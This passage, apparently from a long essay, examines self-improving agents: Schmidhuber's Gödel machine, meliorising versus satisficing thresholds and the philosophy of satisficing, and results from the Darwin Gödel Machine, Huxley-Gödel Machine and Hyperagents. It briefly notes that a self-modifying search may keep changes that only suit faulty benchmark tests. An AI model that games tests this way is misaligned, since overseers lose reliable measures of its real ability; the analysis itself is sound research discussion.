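Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine will always miss some good rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Even a machine with unlimited time and memory must therefore ignore improvements that it cannot prove from its axioms. For some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves any target theorem, so it keeps its initial program for life. A realistic machine must also ignore any improvement whose proof would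 take too much time or memory.

Another possible obstacle is Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. At the extreme, this might mean that only trivial improvements are provable. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite sets of cases, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. This is a good answer to the claim that useful proofs are impossible. However, they may still take too much computation to find, since even a finite set of cases can be far too large to check, as with the 2³⁰⁰ ways of dividing the parcels.

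Schmidhuber also argues that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much about it either. But programmers often make useful changes without proving that they are useful, by testing the new version and keeping it if it seems to work.

Schmidhuber objects to testing because some tests take too long. If the goal is to earn as much as possible over an agent's whole life, fully testing a single program would take that whole life, leaving no time to use the result. A proof can predict how a program will do without running it for that long, and checking a proof is quick.

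Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm tested changes by their results. It lets a learning program modify itself and periodically undoes any changes that were not followed by faster reward. Such programs had already solved a complex task by the time he designed the Gödel machine. He calls the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method could keep changes that were not provably the best. Later self-improving systems have nevertheless returned to testing changes.

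Ten years after the first version of the paper, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that work on a full implementation was still under way. He had built a system called Sleight, in which a running program has about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect and change itself on an ordinary desktop computer. He considered that part of the problem solved. The proofs were harder, because automated reasoning methods commonly assume that the thing they reason about does not change, whereas the prover in a Gödel machine has to reason about a running program that includes the prover itself.

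He was also "not too optimistic" that someone could start such a program, sit back and wait for it to become superintelligent. He thought builders might have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting their systems, much as adults do with children. In 2009 Schmidhuber himself conceded that existing theorem provers could not prove non-trivial theorems in reasonable time without human help. He left open which theorems a designer should supply at the start so that the searcher would not have to prove everything from scratch.

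Real hardware also makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for proof that Yudkowsky made in his announcement of the 2013 paper. If each proof has a small independent chance of being wrong, the risk builds up over many rewrites, as it does with tests.

### Meliorising

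An agent can apply the basic idea of Schmidhuber's rule to plans as well as programs, and can use estimates instead of formal proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this general form meliorising, from the Latin *melior*, "better". It leaves open whether the value of the present program includes what that program might find by further search, a question that Schmidhuber's target theorem settles.

Meliorising is attractive for a limited agent because the agent has to compare only two courses of action at a time. Suppose the van's program has a plan for dividing the 300 parcels between today and tomorrow, and it generates another. It can switch as soon as it calculates that the new plan is better, and it can do the same if it generates a third.

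A melioriser also does not need to know in advance what counts as a good result. If every plan for the day is worth less than 50, a satisficer with a fixed threshold of 50 will never find one it can accept, but a melioriser with a plan worth 15 can still switch to one worth 20. If it then finds one worth 45, it can switch again, whereas a satisficer with a threshold of 20 would have stopped at the plan worth 20.

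The agent can also make this comparison without knowing either value exactly. If it can show that a new program is worth at least 12 and that carrying on is worth at most 11, it can swap. A melioriser needs an upper limit only on the value of its current course, while a maximiser choosing a successor needs one for every program it rejects.

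## What a threshold leaves undecided, and what it can cost

A satisficer may give up a plan for one it rates lower, provided the new plan still reaches its threshold, whereas a melioriser never does. Section 8 of the 2013 paper gives an example in which this wastes most of the available value.

### A lottery that reaches the threshold

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent accepts anything with an expected utility of at least 2 × 10¹⁵. It knows of a plan worth 10¹⁶, five times as much. Instead of carrying out the plan, it could choose a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of that plan, a 60 per cent chance of something worth 0 and a 10 per cent chance of something worth −10¹⁶. The lottery's expected utility is

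0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10¹⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁵.

This is exactly the threshold, so the agent may choose the lottery.

The objection to this choice is that the agent gives up 8 × 10¹⁵ in utility and gets nothing in return. The chance of disaster is not a separate objection, because the figure of −10¹⁶ already expresses how bad the disaster is. By the agent's own utilities, the lottery is as good as a certain outcome worth 2 × 10¹⁵.

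Arbital's *Other-izing* gives a milder case. An agent has a threshold of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98. It could follow a policy worth 0 with a small probability *p*, and the better one otherwise. This mixture meets the threshold if (1 − *p*) × 0.98 is at least 0.95, so *p* can be as high as 0.03/0.98, or about 3 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks people would be fairly disturbed to find an otherwise well-designed AI doing this.

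Both cases follow the same pattern. If an agent with threshold θ knows of an option worth *v*, it can mix in an option worth *w* (where *w* is below θ) with any probability up to

*p* = (*v* − θ)/(*v* − *w*).

In the 2013 example, the agent could accept a 40 per cent chance of the disaster if the other 60 per cent went to the good plan. The expected loss from mixing is *p* × (*v* − *w*), which is never more than *v* − θ. Setting the threshold just below the value of the best known option therefore keeps the loss small, but the builders usually have to choose the threshold before they know what the agent will find.

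An agent that used Simon's search procedure and found the good plan first would stop and carry it out rather than go on to the lottery. His 1955 version would also reject the lottery if "satisfactory" meant worth at least 2 × 10¹⁵, because two of the lottery's three outcomes fall short. The philosopher Michael Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes a later paper in which Simon says that a firm with several acceptable options will choose the best of those it knows about. With this addition, an agent that already knows about the plan would reject the lottery, whatever order it searched in.

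A searching satisficer can still lose just as much by stopping early. If it first finds a safe option worth 2 × 10¹⁵, it stops there and never discovers the plan worth 10¹⁶. This loss is easier to defend, because the agent did not know the plan existed and looking for it would have used time.

### Too many acceptable actions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, argued in 2015 that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The rule allows any action that reaches the threshold, though people tend to imagine that a satisficer will do the minimum needed. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It would still reach the threshold if, before pressing the button, it wrote an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction or sent out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese.

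A reader replied that the agent would have no reason to do anything so elaborate unless it gained some utility from it. This is true of a maximiser, since even a slight loss of utility would make the elaborate plan worse than the simple one. But a satisficer can choose any plan that meets its threshold. If pressing the button is worth 0.9 and the cream cheese reduces this by 0.3, the elaborate plan is worth 0.6 and still meets the threshold.

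A satisficer with a low threshold may have to choose among millions of options that differ greatly in value and side effects. Maximising leaves a choice open only when options tie for the highest expected utility.

An agent can settle the choice by taking the first acceptable option it finds, as Simon proposed. Its search order then determines what it does, so an agent that considers the button first will press it. But another of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a satisficer's choice among several good moves depends on its own algorithm, whereas a maximiser's choice depends on the problem. This is a bigger difficulty for anyone analysing a program that learned how to search than for builders who wrote the search themselves.

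Another way is to choose the acceptable option with the lowest cost:

minimise C(*a*) among all actions *a* with EU(*a*) ≥ θ,

where C might measure fuel, time or disturbance to the surroundings. With a threshold of 50, both of the van's roads pass. If the motorway takes four litres of fuel and the country road takes three, the program chooses the country road. In Armstrong's example, almost any sensible measure of cost would exclude the cream cheese.

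But this rule is a form of maximising, because the agent has to show that no other acceptable action has a lower value of C. It also limits only what C measures, so if C measures only fuel, the program may again send the van across the school playground.

An agent can avoid some of this work by examining its options in increasing order of whatever it wants to minimise, such as distance, and taking the first one that passes. That option also has the lowest value of any acceptable option, and the agent never has to score the rest. This works well for routes, which a program can generate from shortest to longest. It is harder when the agent wants to minimise disturbance to the world, because a one-line plan can have enormous effects.

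### Knowingly taking less than the best

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it can be rational to choose a good enough option when a better one is clearly available. If it can, the agent's choice of the lottery may be defensible.

Slote thinks it can be rational to turn down a better option. One of his examples is an office worker in mid-afternoon who is neither hungry nor full and has a refrigerator of free snacks next to the desk. The worker would enjoy a snack and is not dieting or worried about spoiling dinner, but turns it down because things are fine as they are. Slote accepts that a person who refuses a snack may not regard it as a good thing at that moment, so he also considers a fairy-tale character who is granted a wish. This person asks for enough money to live comfortably for life, although asking for more would bring a better life. Slote finds this moderate and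 sees nothing irrational in it.

He recognised that this goes further than economists' satisficing. The house-seller in their examples does not hold out for the highest possible price, but would still choose the higher of two equally firm offers. The office worker and the person with the wish, however, reject the better option.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, objects with a version of the house sale in which offers of $200,000 and $210,000 arrive together. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it. Philip Pettit had made the same point in a 1984 reply to Slote. He also suggested that someone who makes a modest wish might fear offending the wish-granter or being corrupted by wealth, in which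 case the modest wish may be the best one. Slote agreed that people sometimes have such motives but saw no reason to think they always do.

Schmidtz thinks satisficing is rational only as a means to something larger. He distinguishes a local optimum, the best result in one part of life, from a global optimum, the best result for life as a whole. Someone who insists on finding the best toothpaste wastes time that could go to family or work. Even working out the best time to stop comparing brands may not be worth the effort, so buying the first satisfactory tube can be best overall. Schmidtz thinks this also explains why Slote's house-seller seems sensible. In a real market, a seller who turns down a good offer may never get another, and our intuitions about selling houses reflect that risk even when we are told to ignore it.

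Michael Byron holds a similar position. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Metapsychology's review of a collection that Byron edited, reports that he, Schmidtz and two other contributors deny that satisficing can be rational for its own sake.

*We Are Optimizers*, an essay on the same dispute, gives a test case that involves no search. A seller called Moe has five firm offers, each 20 per cent higher than the one before. He knows about all of them, can accept any of them without delay, and cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the highest is $207,360, so he loses $34,560 by taking the fourth. The essay argues that any good reason for taking the fourth, such as friendship with the buyer, would add to that offer's value. If it added enough to make up the difference, the fourth offer would be the best one, and taking it would not be satisficing.

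*We Are Optimizers* uses the same strategy on the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's holiday example. She was content to stay on the Italian Riviera, although she could have gone to Rome and would have been happier there. Suppose a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units and a day in Rome 12. Seven days are left, the journey takes one of them, and the trouble of travelling subtracts 2. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 and staying 7 × 10 = 70, so staying is no worse. This is a possible explanation, but the figures are made up to fit the choice. Bales's objection to utility functions applies here too, because a critic who can choose the values afterwards can make any contented person look like a maximiser.

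Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, thinks the two sides have partly been talking about different things. He considers an agent that knows all its options and how they rank. It might aim at the best but choose less because of a separate consideration, for example because the best option would violate someone's rights. Tucker calls this motivated submaximisation, and most people accept that it can be appropriate. A satisficer in his sense aims only at enough, purely for its own sake, and takes a lesser option because it provides enough, not because of a competing consideration. Tucker argues that nearly all the existing defences of satisficing, including Slote's, support at most motivated submaximisation.

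He also thinks that the main objection to satisficing fails. It has two premises:

- If one option is better than another, an agent has some reason to choose the better one.
- An agent that has a reason to choose one option may choose another only if some competing consideration supports it.

Tucker accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because he thinks a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. Perhaps a person who is badly off is required to take a better option, other things being equal, while a person who would be flourishing either way is merely justified in taking it. Someone choosing between 9 million units of well-being and 9 million and one could then take the smaller amount without doing anything wrong. Tucker says that critics who simply assume the second premise are assuming what they set out to prove, that satisficing is never appropriate. But he offers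 no positive argument that it is sometimes appropriate, and he calls the result a stalemate.

The stalemate gives little support to the agent that chooses the lottery. Slote's examples concern a person's own good, which that person may be entitled to turn down, whereas the van's program would be turning down its owner's good. An owner might say that any route worth 50 is good enough, but would still be annoyed if the program scored both roads and then took the worse one for no reason. If Tucker's argument succeeds, it shows that such a choice is permissible. But a builder wants a rule that leads to good choices, and a rule that permits bad ones may not do that.

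The case for satisficing as a means is much stronger, and it is the case a limited agent needs. Tucker mentions an argument by Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan that someone who wants the best life overall might do well to form a habit of aiming at the good enough for its own sake. A designer could likewise build a satisficer because no other program that fits the machine would do better. The designer would be maximising, as in bounded optimality, while the agent would just use its threshold.

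### An option set with no best member

A threshold can also help when maximising gives no answer. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock about an immortal who owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so fast that waiting one more day is always better than drinking it now. No day is the best one to drink it, and an owner who keeps waiting for a better day never drinks it.

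Suppose the wine is worth 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* days, so its value rises towards 1 but never reaches it. An owner with a threshold of 0.99 drinks the wine on day 99 and loses at most 0.01 compared with any later day. Choosing some day is better than waiting for ever, and Schmidtz thinks the owner may sensibly set a deadline, such as New Year's Eve, even though no particular day is defensible as the best.

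Tucker cites a philosopher who disagrees, holding that any choice in such a situation is irrational because a better one is always available. For an agent that must act, this shows only that the standard is impossible to meet. But the example does not settle where the threshold should be. An owner with a threshold of 0.5 would drink the wine after a single day, and the rule would permit that too.

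### Setting the threshold

A maximiser needs only a ranking of its options, including gambles. A satisficer also needs a threshold, which its preferences do not determine. For the van, the motorway is worth 58 and the country road 55 on the original scale, and 0.8 and 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1 given by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A maximiser behaves identically on both scales, but a satisficer with a threshold of 50 does so only if someone converts the threshold too, to (50 − 10)/60, or about 0.67. If the threshold stayed at 50 on the new scale, no route would meet it.

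Someone has to decide what counts as enough. Schmidtz suggests that this is easiest when a person knows exactly what to look for. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house Rosenberg saw had 85 per cent, so he bought it. Schmidtz thinks that people with only a vague idea of what they want usually do better to set a time limit and take whatever they like best when it runs out.

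The builders can set the threshold in advance, but it may not suit the options the agent meets. The agent will settle for very little if the threshold is too low, and never act if it is too high. With a threshold of 60, the van's program would reject both roads and leave the parcels in the depot, although either road would be far better.

An agent that calculates its own threshold needs information that, as Simon pointed out, agents generally lack. The survey *Satisficing*, in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, reviews more than 60 years of work and distinguishes risk, where roughly speaking the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. An agent that knows enough to calculate the ideal threshold may therefore have little need to satisfice.

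A threshold that moves with experience, as Simon proposed, handles most cases in which no option passes, but it weakens any guarantee the original threshold gave. An agent that lowers its threshold after every failure will eventually accept almost anything. If the threshold also rises after every success, the agent has no fixed level at which it stops seeking more, so builders who chose satisficing to restrain it may not get the restraint they expected. These problems apply to Simon's procedure as much as to the bare rule, since both need some way to set a threshold.

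Schmidtz mentions combining a threshold with a time limit. The agent stops when it finds an acceptable option, runs out of time or has examined everything. If time runs out, it takes the best option it has found. With a threshold of 60, the van's program would examine both roads, find that neither passed and take the motorway. The agent has to remember only one option to do this. Someone still has to set the time limit, but builders often know when a decision is due even if they have no idea what a good result would be worth.

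### The work of finding an acceptable option

A satisficer needs to score only one option to approve it, but finding an acceptable option can be as hard as maximising.

Suppose the van can carry 100 kilograms, each parcel earns $1 per kilogram, and the depot has six parcels weighing 15, 22, 37, 41, 53 and 68 kilograms. The program searches for a load that earns at least $100. Checking a proposed load takes a few additions. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible loads, including the empty one, and the only one that passes is the 22, 37 and 41 kilogram parcels, which total exactly 100 kilograms.

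Simple methods don't find it. If the program adds the heaviest parcel that still fits each time, it loads 68 and then 22, which earns $90. If it starts with the lightest, it loads 15, 22 and 37, which earns $74 and leaves no room for another parcel.

Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem. In its general form, each item has a weight and a value, and the question is whether some selection stays within the weight limit and reaches a given value. Checking a selection is quick, so the problem is in NP, but it is also NP-hard. With 300 parcels, a program needs at most a few hundred additions to check a load, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible loads.

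Setting a threshold does not remove the difficulty of finding the best load, because a quick method for satisficing at every possible threshold would also be a quick method for finding the maximum. Suppose a program could always tell quickly whether any load reached a given value. With the six parcels, the best load must earn a whole number of dollars between 0 and 100. The program could check whether any load earns at least $50, then check $75 if one does or $25 if none does, and so on. It would find the value of the best load after at most seven checks.

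Many knapsack problems are easier than the worst case. If all the weights are whole kilograms and the limit is 100, a program can consider the parcels one at a time and record in a table the best value it can achieve at each total weight. For 300 parcels, the table needs only about 30,000 entries. But the NP-hardness result allows weights and limits with many digits, and the table then becomes too large to be practical.

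A lower threshold can make the search much easier. With the six parcels and a threshold of $90, six loads qualify instead of one, and the method that starts with the heaviest parcel finds one of them immediately. For knapsack problems in general, reasonably quick methods can guarantee at least 95 per cent of the best possible value, so an agent that accepts 95 per cent doesn't face the full difficulty of maximising.

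These methods can also help when no load meets the threshold. Suppose the 41-kilogram parcel goes missing. No load of the remaining five earns $100, but a program that checks loads one by one has to check all 32 to establish this. A method with the 95 per cent guarantee would return a load earning $90. The best load can then earn at most 90/0.95, or about $94.74, which rules out $100. The program can then lower its threshold or wait for more parcels.

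Not every problem has such a method. In the satisfiability problem, a setting of the variables that nearly makes the formula true is no use. Checking a setting is easy, but the agent may search for a very long time without finding one that works or learning that none exists.

This difficulty applies mainly to Simon's procedure, because the bare rule only defines which options are acceptable and doesn't cover how to search for them. Simon's chess player and Hugo both had clues to guide their search. When acceptable options are rare and there are no clues about where to look, a satisficer needs a good search method as much as a maximiser does.

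## Whether repeated swapping leads to a good program

A melioriser rates its program more highly after every swap, but it can still end up with a poor one. Suppose its first program is worth 10 and its swaps add 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. Its program will never be worth more than 12, even if the machine could run one worth 100.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem seems to exclude this, since it covers every swap that a Gödel machine makes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff still thought the rule leaves too much undetermined to serve as an agent's basic criterion.

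### What the theorem guarantees

If the axioms are true, the theorem guarantees that starting a proved candidate is better than waiting for the searcher to produce another. It does not guarantee that the new program is the best one the machine could have found, though the words "globally optimal" may lead a reader to expect this.

The van's candidate worth 12 deletes the searcher. Suppose that further search now has only a 10 per cent chance of bringing the total to 20, and otherwise leaves it at 10. Continuing is then worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the machine swaps. This is the right decision given the information the machine had, but in one case out of ten it misses the best program within reach, giving up a program worth 20 for one worth 12.

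The guarantee is relative to the initial searcher, so a designer also cannot use it to choose a searcher. If one machine ends up with a program worth 16 and another, with a better searcher, finds one worth 30, both have made a globally optimal swap in the theorem's sense.

One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how modest the claim is. A machine has a fixed time to find a short round trip through every point in a network. Its only reward, given at the end, is 1 divided by the length of the shortest trip it has found. He says the machine will find the shortest path "findable within the limited time, given the initial bias". The initial bias is the order in which the machine tries things. If that order suits the problem badly, the machine might find a trip twice as long as the best one without contradicting the theorem.

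A machine that never swaps also satisfies the theorem, because the theorem applies only to swaps that happen. In the lever example, the proof is short because no later discovery can improve on pressing the lever. If there is always a better program to find, it is much less clear that the machine will ever prove it should stop waiting.

### The asteroid

In an example that illustrates Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's objection, an asteroid is going to hit the Earth, and an agent's current plan would save none of the planet's 7 billion people. The agent then finds a new program that would save 1,000 of them and make no further improvements. If utility is the number of people saved, the new program is worth 1,000 and the current plan 0. The bare rule compares the new program with the current plan as it stands, so it accepts the new program, and the other 6,999,999,000 people die.

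Schmidhuber answers that keeping the old program is worth more than 0, because it would go on looking for better rewrites. Let *q* be the probability that it finds a way to save everyone in time, and suppose for simplicity that it otherwise saves nobody. Continuing is then worth *q* × 7 billion. This is more than 1,000 whenever *q* is above one in 7 million, so even a very slight chance of saving everyone is enough reason to refuse the new program.

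The reply is that the agent must now evaluate suggestions it has not yet seen. It can't run the search in advance, because it would then already have the suggestions, so it needs some general knowledge about its own search, such as how often similar searches have succeeded. The Vingean principle raises the same difficulty about a successor's actions.

A Gödel machine without this knowledge makes the opposite mistake. It keeps searching unless it can prove that *q* is below one in 7 million. If it finds nothing before the impact, it saves nobody, even though it had a program that would have saved 1,000 people.

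An agent that uses estimates can at least make a decision, but it may decide badly if its estimate of *q* is wrong. If the agent estimates *q* at one in a million when it is really one in 100 million, it gives up 1,000 lives for a search that saves 70 on average. Errors of this size are easy to make about rare events.

As in the van example, the agent could avoid the problem by finding a program that makes the same improvement and keeps searching. It could then accept that program without estimating *q*. Builders might therefore want an agent to favour rewrites that leave its search intact. This does not help if saving the 1,000 people uses up the only rocket, because the agent would then have no way to carry out a better plan. Favouring such rewrites also makes the agent slow to accept changes to the search itself, which may be the most valuable ones.

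Yudkowsky's description of the rule as "underspecified" therefore seems fair. A limited agent needs a way to estimate the value of continuing, and the rule does not provide one. Schmidhuber does specify what the agent should compare a candidate with, and his choice is better than the frozen program.

### Where the suggestions come from

The order of suggestions can decide the outcome even when every comparison is correct. Suppose the agent in the asteroid example could also find a program that saves a million people and keeps searching, and later one that saves everyone. Under the bare rule, the agent stops there if it first sees the program that saves 1,000 people, but it can go on to save everyone if it first sees the one that saves a million.

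The bare rule works well with some sources of suggestions. Suppose each suggestion is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, regardless of the agent's current program, and the agent always keeps searching. A melioriser holds the best program it has seen, which after *n* suggestions is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, or 0.91 after ten suggestions and 0.99 after a hundred. Over those hundred suggestions, it adopts only about five programs.

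The same rule can fail badly if every suggestion is a small change to the current program. For example, an agent might have five programs in a row, worth 3, 5, 4, 6 and 9, and only be able to consider the neighbours of the one it is running. If it starts with the program worth 3, it moves to the one worth 5 and stops, because both neighbours are worse. To reach the program worth 9, it would first have to accept the one worth 4, which the rule forbids.

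A Gödel machine's searcher can in principle propose any program, so it need not get trapped like this, although it may take an impossibly long time to reach a good proposal. Schmidhuber also describes how the searcher, if a rewrite leaves it intact, can spend half its time on proof techniques that begin with the one that last succeeded and the other half on fresh ones. The first swap then influences which proposals come next, but only to a limited extent, because reaching a fresh technique takes only about twice as long as it otherwise would.

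The swapping rule protects an agent against changes it can recognise as harmful. How good its program eventually becomes depends mostly on where the suggested changes come from and on whether the agent can tell which programs will lead to better ones.

### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published work towards an implementation in 2012, but the proofs were still the hard part when Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink in 2013. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on programs that design optimisation methods, describes a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until agents based on large language models appeared. Those agents mostly test their rewrites rather than prove anything about them. Neither Steunebrink's interview nor the main papers on the newer agents report a Gödel machine that proved a rewrite useful and then carried it out.

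Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving a change will help is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, a new tool for running tests may confuse an agent if the tool was designed for a different setup, even though more tools would seem to help. Nobody can deduce this from the code alone, so their system makes the change and measures the result.

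### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agents rewrite the code around the language model, including their tools, their instructions and the order of their steps, but the model itself never changes.

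Each rewrite begins with a parent agent from the archive. A separate language model reads a record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then adds the improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. It tests the most promising agents on 200 tasks in total.

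Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. This is the main difference from meliorising. The system then picks its next parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and few offspring. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children has the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 30 per cent and has no working children gets a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

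Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. They also ran three restricted versions. The table gives each version's best score on the subsets of tasks used in the search. The first agent scored 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 14.0 per cent on Polyglot.

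| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, any archived agent can be a parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but this is weak evidence against meliorising. That version replaces its current agent with the latest one that works, even if the new agent scores lower, whereas a melioriser would reject the change.

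The version that always uses the best agent is a much closer match, because a new agent becomes the next parent only if it beats the best one so far. This version roughly doubled the first agent's score on both sets of tasks, so accepting only improvements can lead to a much better agent. But it finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot. A likely reason is that the full system's best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A melioriser would have discarded both, much as the agent with five programs in a row could not move to the one worth 4.

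The source of suggestions matters a good deal. The version in which the first agent wrote every change still chose parents from the archive in the usual way, but the agent doing the rewriting never improved. This version's gains came early and then tapered off, and only 32.5 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. Letting agents rewrite themselves seems to have improved later rewrites as well as scores.

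These comparisons have several weaknesses. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap on Polyglot is therefore probably not just luck in the full system's runs, but the gap on SWE-bench is less certain. The full system's run on SWE-bench also cost about twice as much as those of the versions with no archive or no self-improvement, although all of them had the same number of rounds.

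Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On the whole Polyglot set, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent rather than 38.0, but most of the gain remained, since the first agent scored 14.2. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot without having practised on it, so some of the improvements the system found were useful more generally.

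Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also an unreliable measure of an agent's skill. Zhang and colleagues chose this set because they believed all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, selected because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. These flaws affect comparisons between selection rules less, because each version used the same model and faced the same faulty tests. But a search that keeps whatever scores well might keep changes that only suit those tests.

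### Whether a good agent has good descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting itself, since that is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley, and propose judging an agent by how well its clade does.

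In the simplest case, the value of a clade is the score one can expect from its best member when the search ends. Nobody can know this while the search is running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the share of tests that all the members have passed so far:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 10 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 4 of 20 each. The clade estimate for A is 18/60, or 30 per cent. Agent B passes 8 of 20 and its two children pass 12 of 20 each, so its clade estimate is 32/60, or about 53 per cent. A would be the next parent under a rule based on an agent's own score, but B would be under a rule based on the clade estimate.

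To see which measure is more informative, Wang and colleagues analysed the family trees from finished runs of three systems. The third system was the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as a system in which the best agent so far writes the next improvement. For each agent, Wang and colleagues compared the measure its system had used with the highest score among its descendants. They left the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate, since it would otherwise include part of the result it was being compared with.

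On SWE-bench, an agent's own score only weakly predicted its best descendant's score. The correlation was 0.44 in SICA's tree and 0.41 in the Darwin machine's, which means that agents' own scores accounted for about a fifth and a sixth, respectively, of the variation in their best descendants' scores.

The clade estimate did only slightly better on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51. Wang and colleagues give more prominence to a second calculation, in which estimates based on more tests count for more. On that calculation, the clade estimate's correlation is 0.78, against 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin machine. On Polyglot, the clade estimate is clearly better on both calculations, with 0.87 against 0.27 for SICA and 0.36 for the Darwin machine when all estimates count equally. The evidence that an agent's own score is a poor guide is therefore more consistent than the evidence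 about how much better the clade estimate is.

A more basic limitation is that a new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is just its own score. The estimate improves only after the system has built and tested some children. It is a sensible way to decide which archived agent deserves more attention, but an agent cannot use it to decide whether to accept a program it has only just seen, as the agent in the asteroid example must.

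### The Gödel machine with perfect foresight

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could do what a Gödel machine would do. This connects their work to Schmidhuber's answer about the asteroid, because his rule needs the value of everything that might follow from a program, and a clade's true value provides it. The proof does not show how a limited agent could find that value.

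The assumptions also remove much of what makes the original problem hard. Only the final agent's score matters, so the system loses nothing by running poor agents along the way. It can repeat every test under the same conditions. Finding proofs takes none of the budget, and each rewrite takes exactly one unit. In Schmidhuber's original design, the machine has only one lifetime, so if it faced an asteroid, it couldn't try a rescue plan 60 times and keep the version that works best. It also uses up part of that lifetime whenever it searches for a proof.

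The Huxley-Gödel Machine did somewhat better than the other two systems on coding tasks, which fit the assumptions fairly well. All three began with an agent that solved 40 per cent of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each was allowed 800 tests. SICA's best agent solved 30 tasks (50.0 per cent), the Darwin machine's 32 (53.3 per cent) and the Huxley machine's 34 (56.7 per cent), so the differences are small. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests and made no further changes.

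The Huxley machine used 517 hours of processor time on these tasks, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin machine, partly because it schedules tests differently. The Darwin machine runs a block of tests on each new agent as soon as it is built, whereas the Huxley machine chooses after every test whether to test an existing agent again or build a new one. It builds a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which gives about 55 agents after 800 tests. Because the Huxley machine differs from the Darwin machine in both its schedule and its measure for choosing parents, its results do not show how much the clade estimate contributed.

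In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested the improved agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that it had not practised on. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for the agent it started from and 39.6 for a leading agent designed by people. It solved only one more task than the human-designed agent, but it solved 11 more than the starting agent, which suggests that at least some of the improvement carries over to new tasks.

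### Improving the improver in 2026

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to other tasks, such as grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, and lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The paper reports that agents, without being told to, developed ways to measure their own performance and to keep knowledge for later generations. It concludes that the system improves its own ability to improve.

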